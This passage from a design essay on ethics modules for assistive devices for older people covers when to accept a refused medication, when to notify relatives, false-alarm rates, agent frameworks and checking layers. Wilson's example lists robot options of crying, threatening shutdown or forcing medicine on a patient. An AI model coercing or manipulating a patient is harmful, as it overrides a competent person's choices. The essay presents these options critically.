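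On another evening she declines the tablet, asks twice in five minutes what it is for, and says she is waiting for her mother to come home from work. At lunchtime she was thinking clearly. These are specific signs of confusion, which the refusal alone is not. The device waits half an hour, turns off the radio and explains in a sentence what the tablet does. If she can now say what it is for and what might happen without it, and still doesn't want it, the device accepts her refusal.

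If she can't, the device should get help, more because of her confusion than because of the tablet. Sudden confusion in an older person can be a sign of an infection or a drug reaction and needs prompt medical attention. Whom the device contacts and how much it tells them are questions about notification, but it can get medical help without telling her daughter. The clinician who responds may find that she can't decide tonight but will probably be able to tomorrow. If the dose can safely wait, the clinician can leave it until then. Once she is well, the device should start from step 1 at her next refusal and not count the confused evening against her.

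## Deciding when to tell other people about the user

A device that accepts the woman's refusal must still decide whether to tell anyone else. Notification needs separate rules because nobody can undo it and because it involves another person with her own interests. The daughter may lie awake, drive over at night or feel obliged to argue with her mother.

### Five choices behind one message

A rule such as "notify someone if the risk is high" leaves most of the policy open. The designer has to settle what the message discloses, who receives it, how long the device waits before sending it, whether it asks the user first, and what the user and the recipient agreed beforehand. The table orders some options for the tablet by how intrusive they are.

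| Choice | Least intrusive | In between | Most intrusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | "Please ring your mother" | "She declined a tablet tonight" | A recording of what she said |
| Recipient | A pharmacist or nurse with a duty of confidentiality | A friend she has chosen | The relative she asked the device not to tell |
| Delay | Until her next appointment | An hour, during which she can cancel | None |
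| Asking her | The device sends the message only if she agrees | It tells her first and sends the message unless she objects | It sends the message without telling her |
| Prior agreement | She and the recipient agreed to this kind of message | She accepted "alerts" in general when she set up the device | None |

The designer should begin with the prior agreement, because it lets the user make the other four choices without time pressure. The agreement has to be specific, since a user who agrees to a call after a fall has not agreed to reports about her tablets. The content of a report is usually the easiest thing to reduce. An ambulance crew, for example, needs a list of her medicines but not her reasons for disliking one of them. The delay is harder to set, because waiting gives her time to object but also lets harm grow. EthEl's timing depends only on the harm.

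A mild choice in one row can still have a large effect. The message "Please ring your mother" discloses almost nothing, but a daughter who receives it at ten at night will ask what is wrong, and her mother must then explain or lie.

### How many alarms are real

Notification also goes wrong when the device is mistaken about the danger. Suppose the device must sometimes judge whether there is an emergency, for instance when the woman has not moved for an hour. One in 1,000 of these occasions is a real emergency. The detector catches 95 per cent of emergencies and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other occasions. These figures are invented, but most buyers would consider such a detector good.

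| Per 100,000 occasions | Real emergency | No emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 1,998 |
| No alarm | 5 | 97,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, about 4.5 per cent, are real. Emergencies are so rare that even a small error rate on ordinary occasions produces far more false alarms than real ones. If one such occasion arises each day, the daughter receives about seven false alarms a year and a real one roughly every three years, by which time she may have stopped hurrying to answer.

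Catching every emergency would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 4.8 per cent. Cutting the rate of wrong flags from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise that share to 49 per cent. A designer who wants relatives to take alarms seriously should therefore work mainly on reducing false alarms.

### Asking the user first

The easiest way to remove false alarms is for the device to ask "Are you all right?" and wait two minutes for an answer. Suppose that among the 95 people in real emergencies, 30 ask for help, 60 cannot answer, and 5 say they are fine when they are not. Among the 1,998 people in no danger, 1,898 say so and 100 don't hear the question. The number of missed emergencies and false alarms then depends on how the device treats silence.

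| Policy | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Emergencies with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert at once | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% | 5 |
| Ask, then alert if she wants help or does not answer | 90 | 100 | 47% | 10 |
| Ask, then alert only if she wants help | 30 | 0 | 100% | 70 |

The last policy never sends a false alarm, but it leaves anyone who is unconscious without help. Even conscious people often fail to call for help. Jane Fleming and Carol Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor, and summoning help*, followed people over 90 in Cambridge. Call alarms were widely available, but in most falls that left someone on the floor for a long time, the person did not use one. After a suspected fall, the device should therefore treat silence as a reason to send help.

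In this example, asking first leads to five more missed emergencies and delays help by two minutes for everyone who cannot answer. That delay matters little after most falls but a great deal in a cardiac arrest, so a device with strong evidence of an arrest should call an ambulance while it asks. A spoken question can also disclose information to anyone who overhears it. If the daughter is visiting, she will learn about the missed tablet when the device asks, "Shall I tell anyone that you skipped your tablet?"

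None of this uncertainty affects the refused tablet. The woman has answered the reminder, and she has also answered the question about her daughter.

### Agents that choose whom to tell

Nirav Ajmeri, Pradeep Murukannaiah, Munindar Singh and their co-authors have studied software that chooses how widely to share its user's location. Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues called their framework Ainur in a 2018 poster, *Ethics, Values, and Personal Agents*, and Valar in a fuller account, *Designing Ethical Personal Agents*.

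The framework records what people owe one another as commitments, authorisations and prohibitions. In one example, a student called Aron has promised to let his mother know where he is when he is away from home. At a conference, his academic adviser forbids students to share their location publicly while they are with him. Sharing his location with everyone would bring Aron some recognition but break the prohibition, so the agent tells only his mother. The agent gives each person's values numerical weights for the situation, adds up how far each action promotes or harms those values, and picks the action with the highest total.

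In this notation, the woman's request would be P(device; woman; dose declined; tell daughter), meaning that she prohibits the device from telling her daughter when she has declined a dose. To write the request this way, the designer has to state who made it and what would violate it.

The evidence for Ainur is slight. Thirty-three computer science students imagined themselves in eight places and chose whom to tell where they were, first without and then with a reminder of the values at stake. The reminder clearly changed their choices in two places, on a night hike and in a hurricane, where sharing a location makes people safer. This shows that the framing of a sharing question can affect the answer, but not that an agent would choose well. Ajmeri and colleagues also describe the sample as small and biased.

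As with the Andersons' program Jeremy, a highest total can hide a heavy loss to one person. Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Elessar*, address this with VIKOR, a method for decisions with several criteria. For each action, the agent calculates S, the weighted sum of everyone's losses, and R, the largest single loss. It measures each loss against the best and worst results that the available actions offer on that value. It then combines the two:

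Q = k × (S − S_min) / (S_max − S_min) + (1 − k) × (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

It normally chooses the action with the lowest Q. The number k, here 0.5, sets how much weight the total gets relative to the largest single loss. Weighing the largest loss separately comes from John Rawls's principle that a fair society improves the position of whoever is worst off.

In the worked example, a student called Frank meets his uncle Harold in Times Square. Frank enjoys sharing his location and has promised to keep his mother informed, while Harold cares a lot about privacy.

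| Frank's agent tells | S (total loss) | R (largest single loss) | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 6.0 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Only Frank's mother | 5.0 | 2 | 0.17 |

Telling everyone has the smallest total loss, but Harold would bear nearly all of it. Telling only the mother has a slightly larger total loss but the lowest Q, so the agent tells only her.

The researchers surveyed 58 university students about privacy and used their answers to set up 580 simulated agents, which moved among eight places for 2,000 steps. They compared Elessar with three simpler strategies. In the table, fairness is higher when the gap between the best-off and worst-off users is smaller.

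| Strategy | Average experience | Worst experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Follow the main user only | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Choose the most restrictive option | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Follow the majority | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Elessar did best on all three measures, except that majority voting had a very slightly higher average when most users cared little about privacy. The most restrictive strategy did worst, even when judged by the outcome for the worst-off person. Sharing as little as possible is therefore not always the safe choice, since somebody caught in a hurricane may want others to know. But the simulation gave the agents the users' preferences as numbers and scored the outcomes with numbers of the same kind, whereas a real device would have to estimate those preferences. No older people took part.

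Elessar's idea of fairness is also a poor fit for the tablet. Suppose the woman's privacy has a weight of 3, her daughter's peace of mind has a weight of 4, and the tablet can either tell the daughter or keep quiet. Telling her would mean a loss of 3 for the woman, and keeping quiet would mean a loss of 4 for the daughter, so Elessar would tell the daughter. With only two options, the daughter's 4 counts in full even if the news would relieve her only a little. She could also get her way by exaggerating her worry, and Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones.

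The method suits the Times Square case because Frank's location also reveals Harold's, so both men have a claim to decide. The refusal is information about the woman alone, but a designer could still use Elessar to choose among messages she has already permitted. *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025) has since proposed combining several ethical principles, because any single one can give counterintuitive results.

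### Risk alerts in consumer assistants

Companies that run general assistants have had to make the same five choices, mostly about users who may harm themselves. They started with teenagers. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI promised that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, it would try to contact the user's parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent.

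OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes how the company alerts parents when a teenager may be at risk of self-harm. The parent and teenager first link their accounts. If software detects possible self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case and contacts the parents by email, text and phone alert if they see acute distress. OpenAI expected some false alarms and preferred them to staying silent. It was still working out when to involve emergency services. Parents receive a general alert but no transcript. The Cyberbullying Research Center's *Open AI Teen Safety Blueprint Takeaways* defends this limit on privacy grounds, but notes that parents then have to ask questions themselves. In February 2026, Meta announced alerts for parents whose teenagers repeatedly search Instagram for suicide-related terms, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted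 Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk*.

The scheme for adults is closer to the woman's situation. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a feature that lets an adult name one other adult, who must accept within a week. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then decide whether to notify the contact, within an hour if possible. The contact learns only that self-harm came up in a worrying way. OpenAI describes no step at which the user can veto a particular alert. She consents by setting up the arrangement, and she can remove the contact in her settings.

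The arrangement also accounts for the contact's interests. The sample alert in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe. They can also leave the role, although removal through customer support may take up to a week, according to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*.

Human review makes sense because the danger is rare. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reports that OpenAI estimates about 0.15 per cent of weekly users have chats with signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, the invented detector from the earlier example would flag 1,425 of a million users correctly and 19,970 wrongly, so fewer than 7 per cent of its flags would be correct. OpenAI admits that its alerts can be wrong, but its announcement gives no error rates for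 the software or the reviewers.

Few people may know that the scheme exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that ChatGPT did not mention it to a new user and at first suggested that the reporters were thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. The scheme also did not work in voice mode, which would exclude many people who talk to a device at home.

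The experts NPR interviewed had mixed views. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside had run focus groups with people who had struggled with suicidal thoughts, and they wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, pointed out that people at serious risk often believe they are a burden, so they may not want to name anyone. She wanted to see research before concluding that the feature saves lives.

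Companies also contact the police when a user may harm someone else. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police to chat logs connected with the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in three months, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). OpenAI gave no breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how many were false alarms.

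### When silence fails the user, and when disclosure does

If a device keeps everything its user tells it secret, other people may not know that she is in danger and so cannot help. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) concerns a 29-year-old woman who confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. The risk that nobody else can help is a strong argument for disclosure when life is at stake and the person may be unable to seek help or judge her situation. The argument is much weaker for a competent woman who has decided not to take a tablet, because she can ring her doctor whenever she likes.

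The opposing argument is that people stop confiding in a device that reports them. This matters even if safety is the only concern. Suppose that a reporting policy leads 40 per cent of users in danger to keep quiet about it. A detector that catches 95 per cent of disclosed cases would then catch only 57 per cent of all cases. The young woman's case may also support this argument, since she may have spoken to a chatbot because she expected it to tell nobody.

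Experimental evidence from medicine shows that promises of confidentiality affect what people say they are willing to do. Carol Ford and colleagues (1997), in *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care*, played recordings of a doctor's appointment to 562 teenagers. When the doctor did not mention confidentiality, 53 per cent said they would return. That rose to 62 per cent when the doctor promised confidentiality with stated exceptions, and to 72 per cent when the promise was unconditional. The teenagers were imagining a visit to a doctor, so the percentages do not apply to an 82-year-old and her device. Still, the order suggests that stating the exceptions reduces trust somewhat, but less than making no promise at all.

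The two arguments are compatible if the exceptions are few and the user knows them from the start. The device can promise to keep what she says private unless her life appears to be in immediate danger, she cannot respond, or the law requires disclosure. An exception such as "if I'm worried about you" is too vague, because she could not predict what it covers.

### What the daughter learns

The device should not tell the daughter about the tablet, even if it is one that prevents blood clots. Her mother can decide for herself and has asked the device to keep quiet.

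Even if the device sends no message about a refused tablet, its answers and routine messages can reveal the refusal. If the daughter asks whether her mother took the tablet, the device should not lie. It should answer that it does not discuss her mother's medicines, and it must give the same answer on evenings when her mother did take the tablet, or the answer will reveal the refusal. A nightly message confirming that all is well would also reveal it, because the daughter would notice when the message didn't arrive. The designer can avoid this by leaving medicines out of routine messages.

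The woman can withdraw the agreement she made last year to let her daughter hear about missed doses. The device should warn her that her daughter is relying on the reports, then tell the daughter that they have stopped, without giving a reason. The daughter may suspect something, but she will not assume that her mother is taking every dose because no reports arrive, and she can reconsider what help she is willing to give.

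In an emergency, the device may send information it otherwise would not, but only as much as the emergency requires. If the woman falls and does not answer, it calls the person she has named for falls, or an ambulance if she has named nobody. If she says she is saving her tablets to end her life, the device should ask whether she is in danger now and offer to connect her to a crisis line. If the danger seems immediate, it should call the emergency services and tell her it is doing so.

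When the woman suddenly becomes confused that evening, the device contacts an urgent medical service. It reports when the confusion began, which medicines she takes and that she has missed that evening's dose, because a clinician needs all three. If she has named her daughter as an emergency contact, the device tells the daughter that her mother is unwell and that medical help is on its way, but doesn't mention the missed dose. Once the woman has recovered, the device tells her whom it contacted and exactly what it told them.

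## Showing the user the rules and letting the user change them

When the woman's device does not report that she refused her tablet, she cannot tell from this what it will do next time. It may be following her request, or it may have a factory setting that keeps two refusals private and reports the third.

An ethics module is overt when the user can learn that ethical considerations affect what the device does, see how it represents her values, and change both the rules and that representation. A module is hidden when its rules are in defaults that she can't practically find. Every device needs defaults because it has to act before the user has chosen any settings. But when a default is hidden, someone else has decided how much her privacy or health counts without her knowing that there was a choice.

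Many general assistants are partly overt. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) explains that ChatGPT stores a memory when the user asks it to or when the model picks out something that may be useful later, and that users can review, update or delete these memories. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) distinguishes such memories from inferences, which go beyond anything the user said. The woman would recognise the memory "prefers large print", but the inference "avoids medical advice" might surprise her. She can't tell from either entry what the device will do because of it, so she also needs to see the rules.

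The user cannot change some rules, such as a legal duty or her doctor's estimate of how risky it is to miss a dose. An overt device still shows her these rules and who set them.

### Reasons for openness, and its costs

The first reason is consent. The woman may have accepted "personalised support" when she set up the device, but that does not mean she agreed to let it weigh her refusals against her health. She can agree to that only if she knows about it.

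The user also cannot correct what the device has recorded about her unless she can see it. If the device recorded her as timid because it first observed her in the week after a fall, she would notice only that it had become overcautious. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports that users felt uninformed about what an assistant remembered and powerless to control it. One had to start again in a new environment because the assistant kept applying his first requirement to everything that followed.

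Trust is a less straightforward reason for openness. A woman who reads that her device reports refusals may rightly trust it less. Openness can also produce too much trust. After seeing what a chatbot had inferred about them, 13 of the 20 participants in the study by Yun and colleagues were convinced that AI can understand human values, although the chatbot's answers had matched their own only moderately well. So designers should hope that openness makes users' trust more accurate, even though this will sometimes reduce it.

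Openness also has drawbacks. Reading and checking settings takes effort, and many people never open a settings page, so the defaults have to be acceptable for someone who changes nothing. The device should raise a setting only when it is about to matter. Settings can also confuse users, few of whom could say what an autonomy weight of 1.2 means. The device can instead describe what it will do: "If you decline a tablet, I won't ask again that evening."

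A user who knows the rules might also exploit them. For instance, she could stop the reminders by falsely saying she has taken a tablet. But she has little reason to lie if the device accepts refusals.

Pressure from relatives is harder to deal with. If the woman can switch on reports to her daughter, her daughter can stand beside her and ask her to do it. A fixed rule against reports would protect her better, because she could truthfully say that the device can't send them. The device can ask her again in private before it sends the first report, but that may not help against a relative who visits every day. A designer who expects such pressure can let her remove the reporting function altogether, or sell the device without it.

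### Confirmation, undo and full automation

Studies can partly answer how much control people want in practice. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (Liqian You and Jianlong Zhou, 2026) compared three versions of a system that recognises medicines, gives reminders and records doses.

In the confirmation-first version, the user started the recognition and checked the result, and the system recorded the dose only after she confirmed it. In the second version, she also started the recognition, but the system recorded the dose immediately and let her undo it. The fully automatic version carried out the routine steps by itself, with no confirmation or routine undo, but still displayed a warning if the medicine was wrong. The versions used the same interface and recognition process.

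With each version, participants worked through three scenarios: taking the right medicine on time, responding late to a reminder, and picking up the wrong container. The researchers varied the order of the versions but not of the scenarios. They collected 53 questionnaire responses, of which 44 were complete, and interviewed 11 older adults. The comparisons between versions include only the 32 people who tried all three, and only 27 of them for the autonomy and trust scales.

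| Average rating out of 5 | Confirmation first | Automatic with undo | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and control | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.14 |
| Trust and reliance | 3.86 | 4.00 | 3.72 |
| Dignity and respect | 3.97 | 4.12 | 3.34 |
| Safety and reassurance | 4.22 | 4.09 | 3.22 |
| Transparency and explainability | 4.25 | 4.00 | 3.22 |
| Overall satisfaction | 4.06 | 4.31 | 3.22 |
| Interruption (higher is worse) | 3.06 | 3.31 | 2.62 |
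| People who ranked it first | 12 | 17 | 3 |

Full automation interrupted people least, but they rated it lowest on everything else in the table, and only three ranked it first. It differed significantly from automatic logging with undo on every rating shown. Its differences from confirmation first in trust and interruption were not significant. The study also found no significant difference between confirmation first and undo in the final comparison ratings or the ranking, so it does not show that undo is better.

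The fully automatic version both acted by itself and took away the undo option, so the results do not show how much each change contributed to people's dislike of it. An automatic system with a good undo might have done better. The design also partly determined the low autonomy score, since the scale's questions were about whether people could confirm decisions and undo actions. The lower ratings for dignity and satisfaction are therefore more informative.

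The older interviewees were also split in a way the averages don't show. Of the 11, five preferred full automation, three undo and three confirmation first. Those who wanted full automation often spoke of poor memory, weak eyesight, shaky hands or small buttons, which made each confirmation a chore. Those who preferred confirmation first worried about continuous monitoring and about data leaving the house, and one wanted a physical switch to take the system offline.

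Participants used empty or placebo containers in a single session in a research setting, so nobody risked missing a real dose or had to use the system for a month. The questionnaire sample was a mix of adults with an interest in medication or care, and You and Zhou warn against generalising from it to older people in particular.

They also propose a grid for deciding how much a system should do by itself, based on how routine a task is and how severe the consequences of an error would be.

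| | Low severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Automate, with clear feedback | Automate, with immediate undo or review |
| Not routine | Automate, with review or an explanation | Ask for explicit confirmation first |

Taking a tablet on time is routine and less consequential, a late dose is routine but more serious, and a wrong medicine is rare and serious. People rated each version once, after all three scenarios, so the ratings do not test this grid. Answers to a separate question about which actions to automate give it some support, as 25 participants thought reminders were suitable for full automation. For routine logging, 18 thought full automation was suitable and 18 thought confirmation was needed.

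For an ethics module, the grid also needs to account for whether an action can be undone. A nightly message to the woman's daughter about her tablets would be routine and consequential, so under the grid the device would send it automatically and offer an undo, but the message can't be undone once the daughter has read it. Elsewhere, You and Zhou mention reversibility and want explicit confirmation before a system shares data. A designer can build this into the grid by requiring confirmation before any action the user could not take back. The woman's device would then give reminders and keep records automatically, let her undo the records, and send no new message to anyone until she approved it.

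### Agreeing with a decision and agreeing with its reasons

A designer might want an overt device to give its reasons in terms of what the user cares about. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people prefer an AI adviser that shares their decision, their reasons or both.

In the experiment, 121 participants from the United States and the United Kingdom completed a 21-item values questionnaire and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare for a presentation. If a participant ranked caring for others above achievement, the researchers assumed her values favoured going to the party. One adviser told her to go because being there shows that she cares. Another told her to go because it would strengthen her reputation. The third told her to stay at home because caring for a friend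 also means not overextending herself.

Participants said which adviser they would consult about a similar decision. In 40 per cent of cases, they chose the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite of their decision. They chose the one that matched both their values and their decision in 31 per cent of cases, and the one that matched only their decision in 29 per cent. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative view grounded in what they care about.

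A simpler explanation is that people chose advisers by their recommendations and ignored the reasons. Two of the three advisers always gave the same recommendation, and the third gave the opposite one. If people wanted the shared recommendation 60 per cent of the time and split evenly between the two advisers who gave it, the three would be chosen 30, 30 and 40 per cent of the time, which is almost exactly what happened. The researchers inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire and did not claim that it predicted what each person would do. Only one comparison changed the reasons while keeping the recommendation the same, and the difference there was about two percentage points, which was not significant. A fourth adviser, with the opposite recommendation and the other value, would have helped to separate the explanations.

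Participants then considered using the same advisers for new tasks, without seeing what the advisers would say. There was no longer a consistent favourite. Participants chose no adviser 12 per cent of the time for consulting, 27 per cent for drafting a message and 38 per cent for acting on the person's behalf. The comparison between consulting and acting is the most reliable because both involved the same six tasks, though all the choices were hypothetical. Participants with stronger value priorities were more likely to decline help with consulting and drafting.

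The experiment gives little reason to expect that an assistive device will please its user more by explaining itself in terms of her own values. If such explanations do make an unwelcome recommendation more attractive, they increase the risk that the device will use her profile to pressure her. The device should mention her values only when they determined what it did, as when it keeps quiet because she asked it to. The delegation figures also suggest that a user who likes the device's advice has not necessarily agreed to let it act for her, so the device needs to ask about that separately.

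### From the first day to the regular review

Before its first reminder, the device should briefly tell the woman that it sometimes has to choose between her health and her wishes, that it will learn from her choices, and who could receive information about her. It should then ask the few questions whose answers affect other people, above all who may learn about her medicines. If her daughter bought the device and entered the settings, the device should read them to the woman. It should activate the settings about messages only once she agrees, preferably with her daughter out of the room. The remaining settings can be left until later.

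After that, she can read her profile whenever she likes. It consists of sentences about her and about the device's behavior, each with its source.

| What she reads | Where it came from | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| "You prefer quiet evenings to repeated reminders." | Her choices in the training scenarios | Change it, delete it or mark it as uncertain |
| "Your sleep matters to you." | What she said on Saturday | The same |
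| "I tell nobody when you decline a tablet." | Her request | Name someone who may know, and confirm it twice |
| "Missing one dose of this tablet carries little risk." | Her doctor | Stop the device mentioning it, or ask the doctor to look again |
| "If you fall and don't answer, I call for help." | Her agreement at set-up | Choose whom it calls, or switch it off |

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) argues that users should be able to inspect and edit what an agent remembers, and that regulators should stop developers from hiding these controls deep in a menu. A device without a screen could let the user ask aloud, "What do you know about me?", but before answering it should ask whether the user is alone.

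Next, the device gives a reason with each significant act, such as a second reminder, a message or a change to the profile, because a mistake there would do her some harm. An ordinary reminder needs no reason. The reason should come from the rule that produced the act and name whoever set it: "I'm asking again because you told me in April to try twice." On the evening she refuses, one sentence is enough: "All right, I'll leave it for tonight, and I won't tell your daughter." A fuller record for auditors can exist separately.

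Which evidence a device should cite to explain itself depends on the situation. Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, showed 140 older adults storyboards in which a voice assistant explained a routine reminder or an emergency alert. Explanations that cited live information from the home were especially helpful in emergencies, compared with those that drew on the user's past conversations. If the device thinks the woman has fallen, it should therefore mention what it has just detected rather than her usual habits. Participants also rated explanations more favourably when the assistant was warm and agreeable, whichever evidence it cited, so a pleasant manner could make a poor reason easier to accept. Participants were reacting to a story about someone else's assistant, so these findings may not hold for people using their own.

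The user must be able to undo the device's records and inferences as well as her last button press. If the woman picks up the tablet container to move it and the device records a dose, she needs to be able to correct the record, or her doctor may think she is taking a drug she has declined. Undoing an inference is more complicated. *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that deployed assistants let people edit or disable memories but rarely show where a derived memory came from or let them reverse an outside action it influenced. If the device has cut her reminders because it inferred that she "dislikes fuss", deleting that entry will not bring the reminders back. The device should store with each entry the settings it changed as a result, and offer to restore them.

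The stop control should be a button or a short phrase that works at once, without asking the user why. She also needs to know everything it stops. If one button silences both the reminders and the fall alarm, a user who wants a quiet evening may give up the alarm that would keep her from lying on the floor all night after a fall. Separate controls for "quiet tonight" and "off" would avoid this. Whether the device may ever refuse a correction depends on her capacity, and the designer should not settle that question by making the button hard to find.

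Finally, the woman reviews the arrangement with the device every few months. London and colleagues recommend regular checks on how well an assistant's help fits the activities its user values, because people may drift towards whatever the assistant handles well. A device might be good at arranging medical appointments and useless at her noisy card club. If she came to rely on it, her weeks could slowly fill with appointments. The review can cover what she has stopped doing, which reminders annoy her, and whether the people who may receive messages are still the right ones. To resume some activities, she may need only a lift from a neighbour, with no change to the device.

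### Users with cognitive decline

These controls suit the woman of 82, who can read a short page and remember what she decided. A user with failing memory may need the device's help more than she does but be less able to supervise it. London and colleagues point out that setting up an assistant means anticipating one's future needs and planning around what it can do, which requires the abilities that are declining. Explaining the assistant's limits in advance doesn't solve the problem, because someone who struggles to follow her doctor cannot also watch for what the assistant misses. The assistant can't reliably check itself either, because if it failed to detect that she made a promise, nothing would prompt it to ask her about it.

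For such a user, the choice between confirmation and undo depends partly on how many errors she would notice. As an invented example, suppose that a device records one dose a day and gets 2 per cent of the records wrong. With confirmation, she answers 365 questions a year to catch about seven errors. With undo, she has only about seven corrections to make, but she has to notice the errors herself. If she notices half, three or four wrong records remain. If she notices one in ten, six or seven remain. Confirmation may not do much better if she says yes to everything.

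A designer can give her less to supervise. The device can have fewer functions and accept three answers, "yes", "no" and "stop", which always work the same way. It can say aloud what it has just recorded. One of the older people You and Zhou interviewed liked full automation because it left her less to remember, but felt uncertain when the system did not clearly repeat what it had done. More automation of reminders and records is reasonable for her, within limits that she or someone helping her can understand. It should not extend to disclosure, which still needs separate agreement.

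Someone else can help the user with the regular review, ideally a person she chose while she could still compare the options. The helper needs to see the settings and check the records for mistakes, but doesn't need to see her conversations. If she has been keeping something from her daughter, a nurse or a friend may be a better choice. The helper can correct an error or reduce what the device shares. Sharing more should require the user's agreement or, if she can no longer decide, the agreement of someone with legal authority to decide for her.

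The stop control must work even on a bad day, when she could not explain why she wants to use it. But she may forget that she pressed it and miss a week of reminders. If she agreed beforehand, the stop can last only until the next morning, when the device asks whether she would like it to start again.

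## Building the rules into the device and testing them

A rule that the woman has read and approved protects her only if the device's software follows it. Take a rule that the device tells nobody when she declines a tablet. Engineers can put this rule in a separate layer that checks the rest of the software's proposed actions, in a planner that chooses every action by ethical preference, or in the training and instructions of a language model. Their choice affects what anyone can inspect afterwards and how much a test can prove.

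### A layer that checks proposed actions

Robot control software usually works in levels. The top level sets a goal, such as fetching a drink, the next breaks it into tasks, and the lowest turns each task into movements. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues add an ethical layer between the tasks and the movements. It receives the tasks that would serve the current goal and returns the one that best fits its rules.

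The layer contains a simulator, which predicts the outcome of each task, and a decision module, which compares the predictions. If no task is acceptable, a planner adds new ones, because a layer that could only veto tasks would not help when doing nothing lets someone come to harm. A recorder, like an aircraft's flight recorder, logs the data and the reasoning.

The researchers tried this on two Nao robots, one of which stood in for a human. They used Asimov's laws because the laws are simple and well known, not because they thought them adequate. In one trial, the robot playing the human walked towards a dangerous object while the other robot headed for a safe one. The simulator predicted that neither of the second robot's two possible destinations would keep the human 1.5 metres from danger, so the planner added three points where the robot could step into the human's path. Two of these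 would keep the human far enough away, but both would bring the robot too close to danger, so the module picked the one that left the robot farther from it. The robot blocked the human's path and then continued to its goal.

The log records the options the robot considered, each option's scores, the robot's beliefs and the rule it applied. An earlier version combined the scores into a single number, but Bremner and colleagues dropped this because it made decisions harder to understand and check.

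The layer's decisions depend on its predictions, and the simulator models the human as not knowing which objects are dangerous. That assumption would be a serious mistake in the woman's home. She may know exactly what her tablet does, but the simulator would treat her refusal as an impending accident.

A designer would also replace Asimov's laws with the user's rules. On the evening she declines, the control software might propose reminding her again, messaging her daughter or looking for another task. The layer would reject the first two and return the third, and the log would show why. This works only if every message passes through the layer, because the layer cannot stop a separate program from sending the daughter a nightly summary.

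Shim and Arkin (2015), in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, use a similar component for a different purpose. Arkin's earlier "governor" restricted when a military robot could fire. The new one monitors a patient and a caregiver instead of the robot's own plans. Parkinson's disease can stiffen a patient's face so that caregivers misread her feelings. The robot should step in when either person's dignity is at risk.

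The governor has six if-then rules, each stored with its source and exact condition. If the microphone detects no speech from a patient for longer than a set time, the rule about withdrawn patients applies. The robot then turns its head to her and may ask whether she feels bad or tell a joke. If the safety rule also applies, it comes first. The robot chooses at random between rules of equal priority and between suitable phrases, so an engineer also needs a record of these choices to reproduce a response.

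Because anyone can read the rules, their faults are easy to find. Five of the six apply when the patient yells, swears, interrupts, stays silent or leaves early. None covers a caregiver who shouts at the patient. A patient who walks out has broken an "obligation", and the robot asks her to come back. Yet a competent adult is free to leave a session for the same reason that the woman is free to decline her tablet. An occupational therapy specialist who reviewed the rules asked for responses that did not blame patients. IEEE Spectrum's *Robots Could Act as Ethical Mediators Between Patients and Caregivers* later reported a move towards less accusatory wording.

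A checking layer's result also depends on which options it receives. Wilson, in *Robot Assistance in Medication Management Tasks*, imagines a distressed woman, Patty, who does not want to take her medicine. Her robot could cry or threaten to shut down, give her the medicine by force, reason with her, or express concern. In Wilson's proposed design, a fixed constraint blocks the emotional manipulation, and a calculation of expected benefit, adjusted for empathy, might then rank expressing concern above reasoning with her. But all four options are ways of getting Patty to take the medicine, so even with good constraints the robot cannot accept her refusal unless somebody adds that option.

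### A planner that ranks every action

*Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* describes an eldercare robot that the Andersons built with Vincent Berenz. To choose each action, the robot ranks its options using their duty scores and the principle learned from ethicists' cases, then carries out the highest-ranked one.

If the woman declines a tablet that would bring her only a small benefit, the robot's rules rank staying silent above notifying an overseer, so it moves on. Anderson and Anderson point out that an engineer can trace the clause behind such a decision back to the cases that produced it. Someone who disagrees with the decision can therefore read the ethicists' case about a patient who would lose only a small benefit and argue that the woman's situation is different.

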